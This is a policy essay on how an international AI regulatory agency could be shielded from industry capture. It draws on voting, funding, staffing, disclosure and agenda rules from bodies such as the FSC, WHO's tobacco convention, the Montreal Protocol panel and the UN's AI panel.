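Suppose companies have a 20 percent chance of weakening a rule at any one regulator, and that each regulator decides independently. With one agency, the rule has a 20 percent chance of being weak worldwide. With ten national regulators, the chance that it is weak in all ten countries is about one in ten million, but the chance that it is weak in at least one is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For a local harm, such as a badly run bank branch, ten regulators are safer. For a model that can attack computers abroad, one weak regulator may endanger everyone if a developer can operate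 from its territory.

In practice, national regulators are not independent of one another, because the same companies lobby all of them and officials copy other countries' rules. OpenAI would also gain much more from persuading the US government than from persuading nine other governments, so leaving AI to national regulators would not spread the risk of capture very widely.

Drug regulation provides evidence both for and against having several regulators instead of one. The FDA's refusal to drop the mouse test prevented an even larger cut in testing requirements, which a single captured agency might have made. But national drug agencies in the European Union have competed for companies' application fees, a problem Abraham and Lewis discuss along with capture. An agency that depends on those fees has a reason to be lenient, because a company can take its next application elsewhere.

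A single agency would be easier for outsiders to follow, because a small charity or a developing country could send one expert to its meetings but could not take part in ten national consultations. The small banks' experience with Basel II suggests that even one forum is not enough if outsiders hear about a decision too late.

National governments can also act as a check on an international agency. Lall argues that early lobbying gives companies much less of an advantage when well-informed national legislators have to approve the result, because they can still reject it. Legislators approved the Basel standards too, but the rules were so technical that their approval was largely a formality. Legislators could easily approve a formula for counting a training run's operations in the same way, unless they had their own experts to explain which developers it would exempt.

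## Rules that could protect an AI agency from capture

Legislators can stop a bad rule only after the agency has written it. To keep companies from steering the drafting, the agency would need rules about who votes, who funds it, who works there, whose evidence it uses and who sets the agenda. Other organizations have tried safeguards in all these areas, but few have measured the results.

### Votes in three chambers

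The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body that certifies timber from well-managed forests, lets companies vote but limits their share. Its members join an environmental, social or economic chamber. According to FSC, each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between the global North and South. Within each half, organizations hold 90 percent of the vote and individuals 10 percent, according to FSC's American branch, so a company would gain little by signing up hundreds of individual supporters.

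For its 2025 general assembly, FSC required a majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the votes overall (FSC, 2025). Members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power also had to take part. Abstentions counted towards turnout but not towards the result.

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 30, with ten governments, ten companies and ten civil society groups. Five frontier developers hold half the company seats, and businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, hold the rest. If everyone votes yes or no, the developers need this many allies:

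| Rule | Allies needed to pass a proposal | Allies needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (16 of 30) | 11 | 10 |
| Two-thirds (20 of 30) | 15 | 6 |
| Majority in every chamber (6 of 10 in each) | 13: one company, six governments and six civil society groups | None |
| Two-thirds overall and a majority in every chamber | 15, including at least those 13 | None |

Chambers make it harder for developers to pass a weak rule, but they let the five developers veto a strict one on their own, because the other companies can at best tie with them. Under FSC's turnout rule, the developers could also block a decision by staying away, unless the agency extended the vote until one of them took part.

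The founders could instead require two-thirds of the vote overall and a majority in any two chambers. To block a proposal, the developers would then need either five allies in one other chamber or six spread across the board.

FSC's record is mixed. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, companies blocked important reforms at its 2022 assembly in Bali. The assembly also opened certification to plantations that had replaced native forest between 1994 and 2020, a change that pulp and paper companies had wanted for years. It won large majorities in all three chambers, and many environmental groups were keener on it than the companies were. The change required companies to make up for earlier damage, which may explain the support. Voting by chamber ensures that a rule has broad consent, but the rule can still be lenient.

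Companies could also gain influence outside their own chamber by funding members of the other two. FSC lets one member cast proxy votes for up to five organizations from any chamber. An AI agency could ban proxy voting between chambers and require civil society members to disclose their donors.

### Contact with companies

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention goes much further than limiting votes. Its Article 5.3 obliges member states to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. According to WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. The guidelines also recommend that governments:

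- refuse donations from the industry and voluntary agreements with it
- keep its employees off committees that set health policy and off delegations to the treaty's meetings
- make officials sell any direct financial interests in it
- treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

The treaty's members adopted the guidelines in November 2008, according to WHO, but following them is not strictly compulsory. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), a civil society review, found that 46 countries had got worse at keeping the industry out of policy and 34 had improved. It also reported that companies often bypassed the health ministry and lobbied other ministries, where officials were less aware of the need to limit contact. An AI developer could similarly avoid a strict safety regulator by lobbying the trade ministry.

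New Zealand fell from second place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025 in a global index of tobacco industry interference, according to PHCC, a New Zealand public health research center. RNZ (2025) reported that the government had repealed strong tobacco laws and that two communications staff at Philip Morris had previously held senior roles with NZ First, a governing party. The minister, Casey Costello, replied that the industry had no involvement in health policy, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*. Anti-smoking groups compile the index, and a government can repeal a law for its own reasons, so New Zealand's fall does not prove that the industry caused the repeal.

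Excluding the industry completely would suit AI less well than tobacco. Regulators can learn what cigarettes do from doctors and independent laboratories, but outsiders cannot know how an unreleased model behaves unless its developer gives them access. The tobacco guidelines are also based on the premise that the industry's interests and the public's are irreconcilable, because tobacco kills people who use it normally. An AI developer shares some interests with the public, since a serious accident could ruin the company. The guidelines, if applied literally to AI, would have kept governments from signing the Paris Declaration or the White House accord, because both are voluntary arrangements with developers.

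However, having most of the expertise does not entitle developers to draft the rules. The tobacco guidelines recommend that governments demand information from companies and penalize false answers. An AI agency could likewise question developers' engineers at public hearings but exclude them from the meetings where it sets thresholds and penalties. This would be somewhat slower, because staff might have to redraft a faulty test and hold another hearing when an engineer in the room could have corrected it at once.

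WHO is more flexible with most other industries. Its 2016 Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors bars it from working with tobacco and arms companies but lets it work with others after checking the risks. WHO publishes a register of the organizations it deals with, and treats a charity or foundation as a company if companies have enough influence over it. Business associations can attend some meetings but can't vote. This approach would probably suit an AI agency better than Article 5.3, although the checks take time and depend on companies being honest about whom they fund.

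### Money

The UN's scientific panel on AI can accept private money. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) encourages companies, foundations and governments to contribute, provided the contributions are made public. The panel's donors include Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel's July report named the donors but not the amounts or conditions. They stressed that this omission was not evidence of capture.

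*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing donors' names helps journalists find such ties, but the panel still depends on the donors.

Accountants addressed a similar problem by separating the people who write standards from the people who fund the work. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes how the international accounting board cut its ties to the industry in 2001. Members had to work full-time, give up their positions at accounting firms and take their salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions require the board's standards, which suggests that governments trust it but doesn't show that companies have stopped influencing it.

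An AI agency could charge developers a compulsory fee, set for several years at a time. If the agency spends $200 million a year and one developer donates $50 million, that developer can threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. It could not easily withhold a fee that national law required it to pay. But developers could still offer free computing power or research grants to the agency's advisers, so the agency would have to ban or disclose those too.

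### Staff and advisers

The UN's AI panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals. At most two can have the same nationality or affiliation. The General Assembly requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms. An earlier draft from June 2025 only encouraged disclosure (United Nations, 2025).

Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that they include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The limit on affiliations applies to each employer rather than to the industry, so 20 companies could in principle fill the panel.

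The resolution does not specify what happens after a panel member discloses a conflict. The UN argues in its *FAQ* that disclosure and serving in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish each member's declaration and set up a committee that can exclude members from particular topics. An agency with power over companies would need such a committee even more than the panel does, since the panel only assesses research.

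The Montreal Protocol's technical panel, which advises governments on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, already has rules for excluding members with conflicts of interest. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, members declare their interests every year and report changes within 30 days. A member with a conflict may have to stay out of a decision, or out of the discussion too, but can still answer the panel's questions. This lets the panel use the expertise of people like Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs one of its committees. He is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer of refrigerants and related chemicals, according to his declaration on UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*.

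The panel's members judge one another, though, and can exclude a member against their will only by a three-quarters majority of the rest. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the other 19, so five sympathetic colleagues could block an exclusion. An AI agency should give this decision to outsiders. It could also check declarations before it appoints anyone, as ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, does for some of its committees.

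Governments have phased out about 99 percent of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but they had done most of that work by 2012, when the panel's current conflict-of-interest rules were introduced. The rules therefore cannot explain most of the Protocol's success, though they are compatible with useful advice.

They also cover only current interests. A pending job application counts as a conflict, but the possibility of applying later does not. A cooling-off period, which restricts the jobs officials can take after they leave, is meant to close this gap. The European Commission used to restrict its former members for 18 months. José Manuel Barroso, its former president, joined Goldman Sachs in 2016, 20 months after leaving office. The Commission has since extended the period to two years, and to three for presidents.

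If inspectors had to wait two years after leaving the agency before working in the industry, their knowledge would lose much of its value to developers, because AI changes quickly. But engineers might refuse a job at the agency under that rule. The agency could pay them during the two years, which would be expensive, or bar them only from joining companies they had inspected.

Recruits from developers need a different rule. If ten of the agency's 40 evaluators came from OpenAI, the agency could bar them from OpenAI's cases for two years and still have 30 people to inspect the company. The ten could inspect Anthropic in the meantime if they had sold their OpenAI shares. Otherwise they might profit from a harsh finding against a rival.

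Secondment, in which a company lends an employee to the agency, is riskier than recruitment because the employee expects to go back. WHO does not accept secondments from companies. An AI agency could copy this rule and borrow experts from universities instead, but many academics have less experience with the largest models. A developer could get around the rule by privately promising to rehire an employee who resigns to join the agency, so the cooling-off period should also apply to staff returning to a former employer.

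### Information

An agency that cannot test models has to rely on developers' evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN's panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, but then based many of its claims on evidence from developers or people close to them. In drug regulation, companies' control over the evidence helped them weaken cancer tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of what public testers can add. Gadinis recounts that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request) and published the result. The institute costs roughly $80 million a year, yet it did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The international agency would need a legal right to early access as well as its own laboratory.

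The agency should also publish what companies send it. If a developer claimed that a containment test was too expensive, independent engineers could then check its cost estimate. If a submission contained trade secrets or described an unfixed security flaw, the agency could publish a summary instead. Companies might respond by making their arguments over the phone or through academics they fund. The tobacco guidelines therefore recommend registering lobbyists and affiliated groups, and disclosing records of meetings. Publication probably helps more with detecting capture than with preventing it, since researchers have had to reconstruct past cases from interviews and scattered documents.

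### The agenda

Companies can defeat a motion by keeping it from coming to a vote. FSC's members rank policy motions in a survey before each assembly, and the survey does not apply the chambers' equal weights. If 300 members respond and 180 belong to the economic chamber, those 180 can put their favorite motions first, even though their chamber has only a third of the votes. Motions lapse if the assembly does not reach them, according to FSC.

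Technology companies already have a prominent place in some UN discussions of AI. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union planned the first meeting of a commission co-chaired by Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame. Its members include leaders of Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Benioff said the first meeting would cover AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and AI's impact on areas such as health and education. The commission is not a regulator, but its agenda could shape what governments discuss later. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN already treats the spread of AI as inevitable and relies on companies to pay for much of it.

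The agency's founding treaty could require the board to discuss serious incidents and the computing threshold every year. It could also let any five of the 30 board members add an item to the agenda, and require a vote on it within 60 days. This would stop a majority from keeping a subject off the agenda, but a small group could waste the board's time with repeated proposals. Early notice would also help, since small banks joined the Basel II negotiations too late to change much.

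### Pressure from a developer's home state

Even if all these safeguards worked, a government could still steer the agency on its companies' behalf. The tobacco guidelines keep employees of state-owned companies off national delegations, but they do not stop a trade minister from defending a private company. The Montreal Protocol's panel does somewhat better, because it excludes current government representatives and requires members to declare significant advice they have given to governments.

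Disputes over the UN's AI panel began before it had met. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Inquirer reported that a US representative said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel's limit of two members per nationality partly addresses this concern, but it does not stop several governments from working together.

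Governments have also put pressure on the heads of international agencies. In April 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the director-general of the OPCW. He believed the Americans objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, but he had already lost the job. An AI agency could require a tribunal to rule on its director's dismissal before it takes effect, though this could keep an incompetent director in office longer.

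The accounting board's secure salaries did not protect it from governments either. In October 2008, after the European Union threatened to override its rules, the board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses.

The agency could bar a government from voting on findings about its own developers. If the five developers on the 30-seat board were all American, excluding them and the United States from such a vote would leave 24 members, and a two-thirds majority would be 16. The UN Charter has a similar rule for some Security Council votes on disputes, but Council members have largely ignored it in recent decades. The AI agency's chair would therefore need the power to disregard an improper vote. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, even though it would keep its vote on general rules.

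A government that lost such a vote could also stop paying. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, lost 22 percent of its regular budget when the United States stopped its contributions in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine. If one country paid the same share of an AI agency's $200 million annual budget, a reserve of $44 million would replace its contributions for a year.
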